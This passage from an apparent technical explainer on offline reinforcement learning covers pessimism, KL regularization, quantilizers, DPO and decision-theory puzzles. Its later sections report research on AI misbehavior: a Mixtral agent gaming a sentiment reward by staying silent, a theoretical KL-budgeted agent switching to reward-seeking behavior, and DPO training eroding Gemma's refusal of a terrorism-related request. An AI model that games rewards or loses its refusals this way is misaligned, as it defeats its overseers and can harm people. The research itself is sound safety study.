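value of a ≥ score of a ≥ score of c ≥ value of c − 2b(c)

The first step holds because each score is a lower bound, and the second because a has the highest score. The last step holds because c's average is at most b(c) below c's true value, and c's score is another b(c) below that average. So a can be worse than c by at most twice c's penalty. This limit doesn't include a's own penalty, so it holds however poorly the log covers the actions other than c.

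In the log with two rights, the rule's choice is at most 4.9 worse than left. The corresponding limit for right is 34.6, which is uninformative because no two rewards in this example differ by more than 20. The rule is guaranteed not to choose an action much worse than a well-recorded one, but it may miss a better action that rarely appears in the log.

Jin and colleagues extend the rule to sequences with a method they call pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backward, doing the following at each step:

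1. Estimate each action's value from the recorded rewards and the pessimistic values of the situations that follow.
2. Subtract a penalty large enough to cover the likely error in that estimate.
3. Clip the result so that it lies between 0 and the most reward still available.
4. Pick the action with the highest result, and use that result as the value of the situation.

In the stop-and-continue example, the method gives going right a score of 0 instead of 18. Going left scores about 2.6, so continuing can score at most that. Seven records of stopping would be enough for the learner to stop.

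The guarantee for sequences has the same form as before. The learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty the best policy would incur on average, so penalties elsewhere don't affect the bound. Jin and colleagues also show that in linear problems, where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, no method can do much better in the worst case.

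In those linear problems, an untried action doesn't always get the lowest score. Suppose the analyst assumes that a patient's outcome is a straight-line function of the dose, and the log contains many patients who took 0 or 10 milligrams. The penalty for 5 milligrams is then small, although nobody took that dose, and the penalty for 50 milligrams is much larger. If the relationship isn't a straight line, the penalty for 5 milligrams may be too small to cover the error in the estimate.

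### Between copying and learning

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage of a comparison policy by the largest ratio of how often the policy would take an action in some situation to how often the data contain that action in that situation. For a single choice, this is the policy's largest importance weight. In the example, it is about 1.02 for always going left and 50 for always going right, though the second ratio becomes infinite if the logging policy never goes right. They write C* for the best policy's ratio. Many earlier guarantees required good coverage of every policy at once. Steier treats coverage as a factor that multiplies the number of records a learner needs.

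If an expert made all the choices in the log, C* is 1 and the analyst can simply copy them, which is called imitation learning. If the log contains a wide mixture of choices, copying works poorly and the analyst needs the rewards. Often the analyst doesn't know which kind of log they have. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the lower-confidence-bound rule can adapt to both. For single choices in S different situations, with N records, its expected shortfall from the best policy is at most on the order of

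√(S × (C* − 1) / N) + S/N

With expert data the first term disappears, so halving the shortfall takes twice as many records, compared with about four times as many for more mixed data. The S/N term accounts for cases where the best action never appears in the log. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The result has an exception when there is only one situation. If the best action makes up more than half of the logging policy's choices, the shortfall from picking the most common action shrinks exponentially as the log grows. The lower-confidence-bound rule can't match this without performing worse on mixed data. With a huge penalty, the rule picks the most common action, and with a tiny one it picks the action with the highest average, so the best penalty size depends on who produced the log. For longer sequences, Rashidinejad and colleagues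 prove that the rule's dependence on N is the best possible for both nearly expert data and clearly mixed data. They conjecture that the rule also does well in between.

### Pessimism with neural networks

A robot's exact joint angles rarely repeat, so analysts usually can't count how often an action appears in a given situation. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changes the training of the network instead. Its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, has an extra term:

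loss = half the usual squared error + α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

The extra term lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favors and raises the values of actions in the log. The effects cancel where the two sets of actions coincide. The number α sets the strength of the pessimism.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that, if the network can fit any values exactly, the size of the underestimate depends on the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies. For a single choice, this divergence is the importance weight averaged over the target policy's own choices, minus 1. In the example, it is 49 for always going right and 0.02 for always going left. The scores are therefore 10 − 49α for right and 5 − 0.02α for left, so right scores higher only if α is below about 0.1.

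In this formula, the underestimate depends on the proportion of each action in the log but not on the log's length. The penalty for right is the same whether it appears in 2 of 100 choices or 20,000 of a million, although 20,000 records would be enough to estimate its value accurately. A Hoeffding penalty would be a hundred times smaller in the second case. Users of conservative Q-learning therefore have to choose α to suit the data.

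The method also guarantees a lower bound only on the policy's overall value, not on the value of each action. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves this bound, provided that the policy changes slowly during training. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested the method on mixtures of expert and random data from two simulated robots, and the method's performance fell as the random share grew. This fits the formula, because more random data makes the expert's actions rarer in the log, which increases the penalty on a policy that takes them.

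Other methods estimate uncertainty from the difference between networks' estimates. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two value networks and subtract a multiple of half the difference between their estimates from the average. If the two estimates for an action are 12 and 4, the average is 8 and half the difference is 4. With the multiple set to 1, as in their tests, the score is 4, the lower of the two estimates. Zhang and colleagues use this score to steer training toward more reliable actions near the current policy, and report that it improved two existing algorithms. But networks that extrapolate in the same way can give similar wrong values for an untried action, which makes the penalty too small.

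Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to methods that predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Earlier methods lowered their estimates of an action's best, middling and worst outcomes by the same amount. Extreme outcomes are rarer in the data, so Iwaki and Osogami apply larger penalties where the predictions of ten networks differ more. Their method did better than a uniform penalty on a simulated inventory-management task.

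### Good behavior from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that offline agents often perform well without having learned from the rewards in their data. They replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms, on 15 datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots and 15 tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects.

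On several of the hopping and walking datasets, the two algorithms with the strongest theoretical pessimism generally learned good policies from the wrong rewards. On the hopping task, these policies often did much better than both the logging policy and a direct copy of it, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. The robots also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this. In most of the arm tasks, the same two algorithms, trained on wrong rewards, roughly matched or beat a policy that copied the data.

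Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism and the way people collect data. When a simulated robot falls, the recording stops. A pessimistic agent has no data about what follows and assumes the worst, so it learns to avoid falling. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1 per step and an agent trains with every reward set to 0. It expects 0 per step while it stays within the data and −1 per step once it leaves, so it tries to stay. In these datasets, staying within the data for a long time means staying upright, and the robot also travels well in the longest recordings. Li and colleagues call the agent's tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct, and they call the helpful pattern in the data a positive bias. They prove that, given enough pessimism and enough data, the two lead to nearly optimal behavior even with wrong rewards.

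The failures support this explanation. In the datasets for halfcheetah, a two-legged running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so a recording's length does not indicate its quality. Agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better there than the logging policy or a copy of it. Wrong rewards also hurt performance on datasets that mixed many policies, because an agent could stay within those data in many ways, some of them bad. The algorithm mattered too, and conservative Q-learning trained on wrong rewards failed almost completely on one of the walking robots.

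The log of 100 choices shows the same effect on a small scale. If someone replaced every recorded reward with 10, left would score 7.5 and right would still score 0. The rule would choose left only because the log contains left more often than right.

An algorithm can therefore do well on a benchmark while making little use of the rewards. To find out how much the rewards contribute, Li and colleagues suggest also training the algorithm on wrong ones. They also suggest making agents safer by deleting all unsafe steps from the data, so that pessimism keeps the agent away from them. In preliminary tests, this did about as well as specialized safety methods on most tasks. But pessimism can also preserve bad habits. If the people who produced the data treated some group unfairly, a pessimistic agent may do the same, even after the rewards are corrected.

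### The pattern of the penalties

Many researchers have worried that too much pessimism stops an agent from generalizing. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of the penalties matters more than their size. Suppose two clinics have identical patients, but one log contains 50 lefts and 50 rights while the other contains 98 lefts and 2 rights. If right averages 10 in both, the lower-confidence-bound rule picks right in the first clinic (6.5 against 1.5) and left in the second. This difference comes entirely from the logs, but a network that learns these scores may carry it over to a third clinic.

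Weltevrede and colleagues study problems with a known symmetry. Their example is a simulated arm that has to reach the center of a circle from a shoulder fixed somewhere on the edge. Turning the whole picture doesn't change which movements are best. They trained networks on four shoulder positions, a quarter-turn apart, and tested them on others. The training values were deliberately too low, by up to a chosen amount, on a task where the highest possible return is about 1. The average test returns were:

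| Largest underestimate | Penalties that respect the symmetry | Penalties that break it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

With symmetric penalties, even an underestimate ten times as large as the best return did no harm. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, symmetric pessimism of any size allows perfect generalization with high probability if the best actions keep a large enough lead over the others in the training situations. They also prove that mild asymmetric pessimism can generalize worse than extreme symmetric pessimism.

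Real logs rarely cover symmetric situations equally, so Weltevrede and colleagues also tested ways to restore the symmetry. They trained agents on logs from a single shoulder position. With a log of mediocre behavior, the average return at new positions was 0.32. Adding rotated copies of the data raised it to 0.61, and penalizing the network for giving different outputs on the original and rotated versions raised it to 0.85. These results come from one simulated task with a symmetry the researchers knew in advance. The theorems also assume that the pessimistic values already rank a best action first in the training situations, so they cover how a good choice carries over to new situations but not whether pessimism has wrongly rejected an untried action.

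### Is the worst case the right thing to plan for?

The case for pessimism depends on which possible worlds the analyst considers. Regret is the difference between the value of the best action and the value of the chosen one. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller maximum regret across those worlds. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) applies this standard to rules that score each action by its average reward plus or minus an adjustment for uncertainty, with the number of records of each action fixed in advance. It shows that pessimistic rules, which subtract the adjustment, are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but so are optimistic rules, which add it, and neutral rules, which make no adjustment.

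Avoiding the worst outcome and avoiding the worst regret are different aims, and they lead to different choices in the harder log. Left is worth 5, and right could be worth anything from 0 to 20. A pessimist goes left because it has the higher guaranteed reward. But going left has a regret of 15 if right is worth 20, while going right has a regret of at most 5, so right is better by worst-case regret. Going right with probability 0.75 is better still, with a worst-case regret of 3.75.

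This need not conflict with the proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that picking the action with the highest average can fail badly where pessimism succeeds, because that proof applies only to worlds in which the log covers the best action well. The restriction is reasonable if the people who produced the log were competent, and in that case they probably had a reason for rarely choosing an action. If they chose out of habit, or never thought of the alternative, a lack of records is weak evidence about an action's value.

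*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* then proposes a criterion that does favor pessimism. It weights the regret in each world by how hard it is to predict the best action's value from the log, so missing a good action counts for less when the log has little data on it. This weighting matches what pessimistic rules do well, but an analyst who most wants to discover neglected actions has no reason to adopt it.

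A Bayesian analyst gives each possible world a probability, updates those probabilities using the log, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, instead of planning for a single worst world. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) shows that the best policy by this standard generally has to adapt to what happens after deployment, and that a fixed pessimistic policy can do arbitrarily badly by comparison.

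Suppose the agent will face the choice between left and right ten times, and the log contains only left choices. The analyst believes that right either always pays 20, with probability 0.2, or always pays 0. Going left every time earns 50, and going right every time earns 40 on average. An adaptive agent can try right once, stay with it if it pays 20, and otherwise return to left. This earns 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 45 = 76 on average.

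The 0.2 has to come from the analyst's prior. With ten choices ahead, trying right once is worthwhile if the prior probability that it yields 20 is above about 3%. With only one choice, that probability would have to be above 25%.

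## Behavior regularization: staying close to what was done before

Behavior regularization penalizes or forbids departures from the logging policy, whatever the estimated values are. Unlike pessimism, it doesn't need a lower bound on the value of every action, including actions nobody has tried. In the log of 100 lefts, an analyst who forbids unsupported actions keeps going left, whether a network estimates the value of right at 18 or at a million. Learning from outside the log that the reward for right is never less than 6 would make a pessimist switch to right, but this analyst would still go left.

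### Rules for staying close

A support constraint forbids unsupported actions and lets the learned policy choose freely among the others. If the logging policy went right with probability 0.02 and the threshold for support is 0.01, the learned policy is allowed to go right every time. With a threshold of 0.05, it is never allowed to go right. Fujimoto and colleagues use a looser version of this rule to address extrapolation error. A network trained on the log proposes actions similar to the recorded ones, and the agent takes a proposal with a high estimated value.

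A divergence penalty charges for shifting probability, and charges more for shifting it to rare actions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target policy π from the logging policy μ:

KL(π‖μ) = the sum over actions of π(a) × ln[π(a) / μ(a)]

The KL divergence of the target policy from the logging policy is the average logarithm of the importance weight when the target policy makes the choices. If the logging policy goes right with probability 0.02, the divergence is 1.27 for a target policy that tosses a coin to choose between left and right, and 3.91 for one that always goes right. If the logging policy never goes right, the divergence is infinite for any target policy that ever does.

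Total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, lacks this last property. With a limit of 0.1, a policy can go right a tenth of the time even in the harder log. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that when an agent maximizes estimated value under such a limit, only the actions with the highest estimated value become more likely. If that estimate is wrong, all the probability that the limit allows to move goes to the wrong actions.

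Implicit Q-learning, which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in 2021, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. Instead of taking the highest estimate over all actions, it summarizes the values of the recorded ones with an expectile, a kind of average that can give more weight to high values. The expectile m at level τ satisfies

τ × (average amount above m) = (1 − τ) × (average amount below m)

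Suppose left is worth 5 and makes up 98% of the records, and right is worth 10 and makes up 2%. At τ = 0.5, m is the average, 5.1. It rises to 5.8 at τ = 0.9 and 8.3 at τ = 0.99, and approaches 10, the value of the best recorded action, as τ approaches 1. If the log contains only left, m is 5 at every τ. The learner then values continuing at 5 in the earlier choice between stopping for 12 and continuing to left or right, so it stops.

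Implicit Q-learning turns these values into a policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a post that builds on Ni and colleagues' paper, describes this weighted imitation as a common offline method. The learner cannot imitate an action that was never recorded, however good it might be.

### A budget of departures

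A penalty that applies equally at every step is hard to set. With a strong penalty, the learned policy can barely improve on the logging policy, and with a weak one, errors build up over long sequences. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor, 2023) instead lets the agent choose freely at up to B steps and has it follow the logging policy at the rest.

To decide where to spend the budget, the agent learns a value Q(s, b, a) for each action a in situation s with b departures left. While some budget remains, the value of the next situation s′ is the larger of these two quantities:

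- the highest Q(s′, b − 1, a′) over all actions, which uses up one departure
- the average Q(s′, b, a′) over the logging policy's actions, which uses none.

Once the budget runs out, the update uses only the logging policy's average. Liu and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the best values achievable within the budget, if the values are computed exactly.

A budget also limits how far a bad estimate can spread. In the earlier loop, where going left forever was worth 50, the estimate for left grew without limit if the network's estimate for right was always 20% higher. With a budget of one departure, the estimate for left settles at 59, and with ten, at about 180.

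Liu and colleagues tested the method on 15 simulated tasks, each scored so that 100 is roughly expert performance. It scored 1,142 in total, against 1,070 for implicit Q-learning and 1,066 for conservative Q-learning. Most of its lead over implicit Q-learning came from nine walking, hopping and running tasks, but on those nine, two methods that learn a model of the environment scored higher, at 753 and 789 against its 746. The underlying algorithm also mattered a lot, as a second version of the budgeted method that used a different algorithm scored only 873.

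On the nine robot tasks, a single departure per episode was enough to roughly match implicit Q-learning, although an episode can last 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that these tasks favor imitation, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents trained on such data can do well even with the wrong rewards. Departing at random steps worked less well than planning when to depart.

The budget limits how often the agent departs from the logging policy, but not what it does when it departs. In the harder log, the agent needs only one departure to move right, and it does so because the network's guess for the value of that action was 18.

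### The KL-regularized policy

With a KL penalty, the best policy has a simple formula. Let v(a) be the estimated value of action a, and let β set the strength of the penalty. The policy should maximize

the sum over actions of π(a) × v(a) − β × KL(π‖μ)

while its probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for handling such a condition. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

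v(a) − β × (ln[π(a) / μ(a)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = μ(a) × exp(v(a) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action's new probability is therefore proportional to its logging probability times the exponential of its value divided by β.

Take the values 5 for left and 10 for right as given. The odds of right are then its logging odds times exp(5/β). The table shows the new probability of right for three logging probabilities:

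| β | Logging probability 0.02 | One in a million | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | above 0.999 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.00015 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.000003 | 0 |

A weak enough penalty can make the learned policy choose right almost every time, however small right's logging probability is, as long as it is above 0. If it is exactly 0, the learned policy never chooses right for any β, even if right's estimated value is raised to a million.

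Adding the same number to every value changes Z but not the policy, so unlike with plain importance weighting, the result doesn't depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Multiplying every value by 10 does change the policy, so the analyst has to choose β to suit the size of the rewards.

The analyst may also have to estimate the logging probabilities from the log. If the log happens to contain no instances of going right, the observed proportion is 0, and an analyst who relies on it will get a policy that never goes right, even if the true probability was 0.02.

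The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original policy as a prior and the reward as evidence. At β = 1, the values 5 and 10 favor right by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, so prior odds of 1 to 49 become about 3 to 1. If the original policy gives an action zero probability, that probability stays zero whatever the reward.

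A Bayesian who assigns a hypothesis zero prior probability is certain that it is false, but a logging probability of zero means only that someone never took an action, perhaps because they never thought of it. The formula still excludes the action as completely as a zero prior excludes a hypothesis.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that caps the importance weight. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The agent's utility function leaves out something its operators care about, so an action that maximizes the function may be disastrous.

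A q-quantilizer ranks actions by estimated utility and keeps the best fraction q, measured by the base policy's probabilities. It then picks at random within that fraction, in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 0.1 and the logging policy as the base, the best tenth contains all 0.02 of right's probability and 0.08 of left's, so the quantilizer goes right a fifth of the time. With q = 0.02 it always goes right. It never goes right if the base policy never does.

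By construction, no action's probability is more than 1/q times its base probability μ(a). For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

the sum of π(a) × c(a) ≤ the sum of [μ(a) / q] × c(a) = (1/q) × the sum of μ(a) × c(a)

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times the expected harm from the base policy. The operators don't have to know what the harm is or which actions cause it, but they need good reason to think the base policy is fairly safe. If ordinary actions carry large risks that large benefits usually outweigh, a quantilizer could multiply the risks but not the benefits.

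The proof also assumes that harm depends only on the action. This assumption can fail in a policy-dependent environment, such as one with a predictor that reacts to what the agent is disposed to do. An action could then do more harm when a quantilizer takes it than when the base policy does.

The bound covers a single decision. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of choices can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy. Harm that arises only from that combination can grow by the same factor. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at ten but leaves less room for improvement.

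### Preference training and responses outside the data

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text so far is the situation and the next token is the action, though it is often simpler to treat a whole response as one action. After training the model to predict text, developers may use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, often a copy saved before this stage. The reference model takes the place of the logging policy. It normally assigns every response a probability above zero, so untried responses here are ones it practically never produces.

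Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of comparisons, each with a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. It uses the KL formula in reverse. If π is the best policy for some values, the value of a response must be

β × ln[π(response) / μ(response)] + a constant for the prompt

where μ is the reference model. DPO adjusts the model so that this implied value is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. The constant cancels in the comparison, so the method controls the gap between the two responses without fixing the probability of either.

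Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with probability 0.1, and all other responses share the remaining 0.8. If training lowers the chosen response to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.005, the training objective improves because the chosen response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But the total probability of the other responses has risen to 0.945. The data don't determine how this is divided among them, because every division fits the comparison equally well.

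Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of chosen responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply reduced the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, even on test data. It attributes this partly to pairs of nearly identical responses, such as two sentences about Dan getting a coke that differ by a few words.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 64 prompts. One training step on a single comparison made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely affected unrelated responses. It also made responses similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely, although they were not in the comparison. With many comparisons, these side effects interfered with one another, which may be one cause of likelihood displacement.

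Some of the responses that gain probability are harmful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Razin and colleagues with Gemma-2B-it, a small model from Google. The model at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals and could make the model comply. Removing pairs whose two responses the model represented too similarly could prevent this more effectively than also training the model to imitate good responses.

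### Can reinforcement learning find new answers?

Many developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. To find out whether this produces answers the original model practically never gives, researchers count the problems each model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, did this with 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

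| Model | Solved in one attempt, before training | After | Solved within 256 attempts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.3% | 19.8% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.8% | 28.3% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

Training considerably raised the success rate on a single attempt, but the advantage disappeared with 256 attempts. We would expect this if training mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already find. The model's answers also became less varied. Sixteen responses from the smaller model had 15.6 different openings on average before training and 3.2 afterward.

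The loss of variety may be avoidable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues generated responses with the original 4B model, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on single attempts. Within 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model. It also solved more than the original model, but that difference could be due to chance.

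In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why models often learn nothing from the hardest problems. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the reward-driven part of training. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16.

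Their remedy is to train the model on a few solutions written by a teacher before each round of reinforcement learning. They tested it on five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average, while adding the teacher's solutions raised it by 9.8 points. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed 256 times, 226 became solvable. But the models now failed on 38 problems they had previously solved, so the number of unsolved cases fell by 188. The gains depended on solutions from outside the model, so they don't show what a model can discover through reinforcement learning alone.

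In one exception, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME problems from 12.2% to 36.7% within 256 attempts, slightly above the 33.3% it reached with the teacher. But the untrained model had solved none of these problems on a single attempt, while the base version of the same model solved 20.8% in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' tests. Cai and colleagues' test conditions may have held back the untrained model, so some of the improvement may not reflect new mathematical ability.

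Counting successes in 256 attempts cannot fully settle the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. If training raises the success rate to one in 50, the model will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts. The problem then looks newly solvable, although training only amplified a solution the model could already produce. These experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they may not predict the results of much larger training runs.

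Developers often train a model by imitation before reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* warns that this can narrow the model's behavior twice. Imitation makes responses outside a small dataset unlikely, and reinforcement learning then mostly reweights the responses that remain. The post recommends letting the model move further from that dataset while still limiting how far it departs from the broader base model. It still recommends caution when developers will deploy a policy without further learning, or when trying unfamiliar actions would be dangerous.

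### Staying close to an imperfect imitation

A KL penalty can rule out an action only if the reference policy gives it probability zero. Cohen and colleagues object that developers who want a model to stay close to trustworthy people can only use an imitation of those people as the reference policy. Suppose the people would never turn right, but their imitator gives turning right a probability of one in a million because the records of their behavior don't exclude it. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

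Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts how the people behave. Now write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
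2. If the event and the reward are easy to describe, the variant is only slightly longer. If it needs Δ extra bits, its prior probability is at least 2 to the power −Δ times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between them.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to the reward-seeking behavior. An agent can switch to that behavior at a total KL cost of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

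The third step repeats the two-worlds argument with two hypotheses about people in place of the two worlds. If Δ were 30, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and the switch would add about 21 nats (units based on natural logarithms) to the KL divergence. More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible for a very long time.

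Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect in Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student and got a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave a reliable reward of 0.5. Establishing the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it added very little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

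With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the original model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than its budget suggests. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time.

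The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that their agent's silence was simple for a reason other than the theorem's, which is that the behavior maximizes reward. The objection is also limited to agents that search for high rewards while staying close to an imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced systems that only imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

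Another reply is that an agent able to predict rewards in an unfamiliar situation should also be able to predict how people would normally behave there. But the rewards can be easier to predict. It is easy to recognize that someone has won a game of chess or cured malaria, even if nobody would have thought of the steps that led there.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted people gives it. Suppose there are two such models, one in which the people always go left and another in which they go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.9, never goes right, and asks for help with the remaining probability, 0.1. If the true model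 is among the plausible ones, any action the people would never take gets probability 0, so a finite KL budget rules it out.

Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for a large language model. It would also sometimes stop to ask for help. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behavior could limit what a highly capable system achieves.

A quantilizer is less sensitive to small errors in the imitator than a policy with a KL budget. If the imitator gives a forbidden plan a probability of one in a billion, a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat can raise this to about 6%. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among whole plans can raise it to at most one in 100 million. The same cap applies to an excellent plan that is equally unlikely under the imitator.

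## Conditioning on an action of probability zero

A KL penalty rules out any action that the logging policy never takes. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can also rule out an action without any logged data, by being certain that it won't take the action.

### An undefined value

EDT scores an action by averaging over the states the world might be in. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, writes the expected utility of an action A as

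the sum over states S of P(S | A) × V(A and S)

where V(A and S) is the value of taking A in state S, and P(S | A) comes from the ratio formula given earlier, P(S and A) / P(A).

Suppose the agent in the 5-and-10 problem cares only about money, thinks it will take the 10-dollar bill with probability 0.02, and is sure that taking it means having 10 dollars. The conditional probability of having 10 dollars given that it takes the bill is 0.02/0.02 = 1, so the expected utility of taking the 10 is 10. The expected utility is still 10 if the probability of taking the bill is one in a million. If that probability is zero, the ratio is 0/0, so the expected utility is undefined and EDT can't rank the 10 against the 5. An expected utility of 0 would instead rank the 10 below the 5.

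An agent that has to choose still needs some number for the other bill, and the ratio formula allows any number. The table shows what happens if the agent picks one and then takes the bill with the higher value:

| Bill the agent is certain it will take | Value it gives that bill | Value it gives the other bill | Bill it then takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | The 10, so it was wrong about itself |
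| 5 | 5 | 0 | The 5, as it expected |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | The 10, as it expected |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | The 10, as it expected |

In the second row, the agent correctly predicts its choice and its payoff, yet it gets 5 dollars less than it could have every time. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of false belief about the 10 a spurious counterfactual. The belief in the last row is just as false but harmless. Someone who knows they will take the 10 might think they would take the 5 only if they were blind, but they still end up with 10 dollars.

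Real agents may still face the problem, even though their hardware can fail and so no action has a probability of exactly zero. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can fall into the same trap within that 95%. Also, a value can be well defined without being sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left of two paths, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, the agent is probably broken and can expect trouble. This may be a correct conditional expectation, but an agent that goes left because of it has not considered where the right path leads.

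### A self-fulfilling proof

Demski and Garrabrant also give an example that leaves nothing vague about what the agent believes. The agent and its world are two short programs, and each has access to the other's source code. The world pays 5 if the agent takes the 5, and 10 if it takes the 10. The agent does the following:

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the 5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
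2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though the 10 pays more and is also the default. The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument goes as follows:

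1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes the 5.
2. The world pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true as well.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable. The formal system can establish this by following the two programs.
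5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

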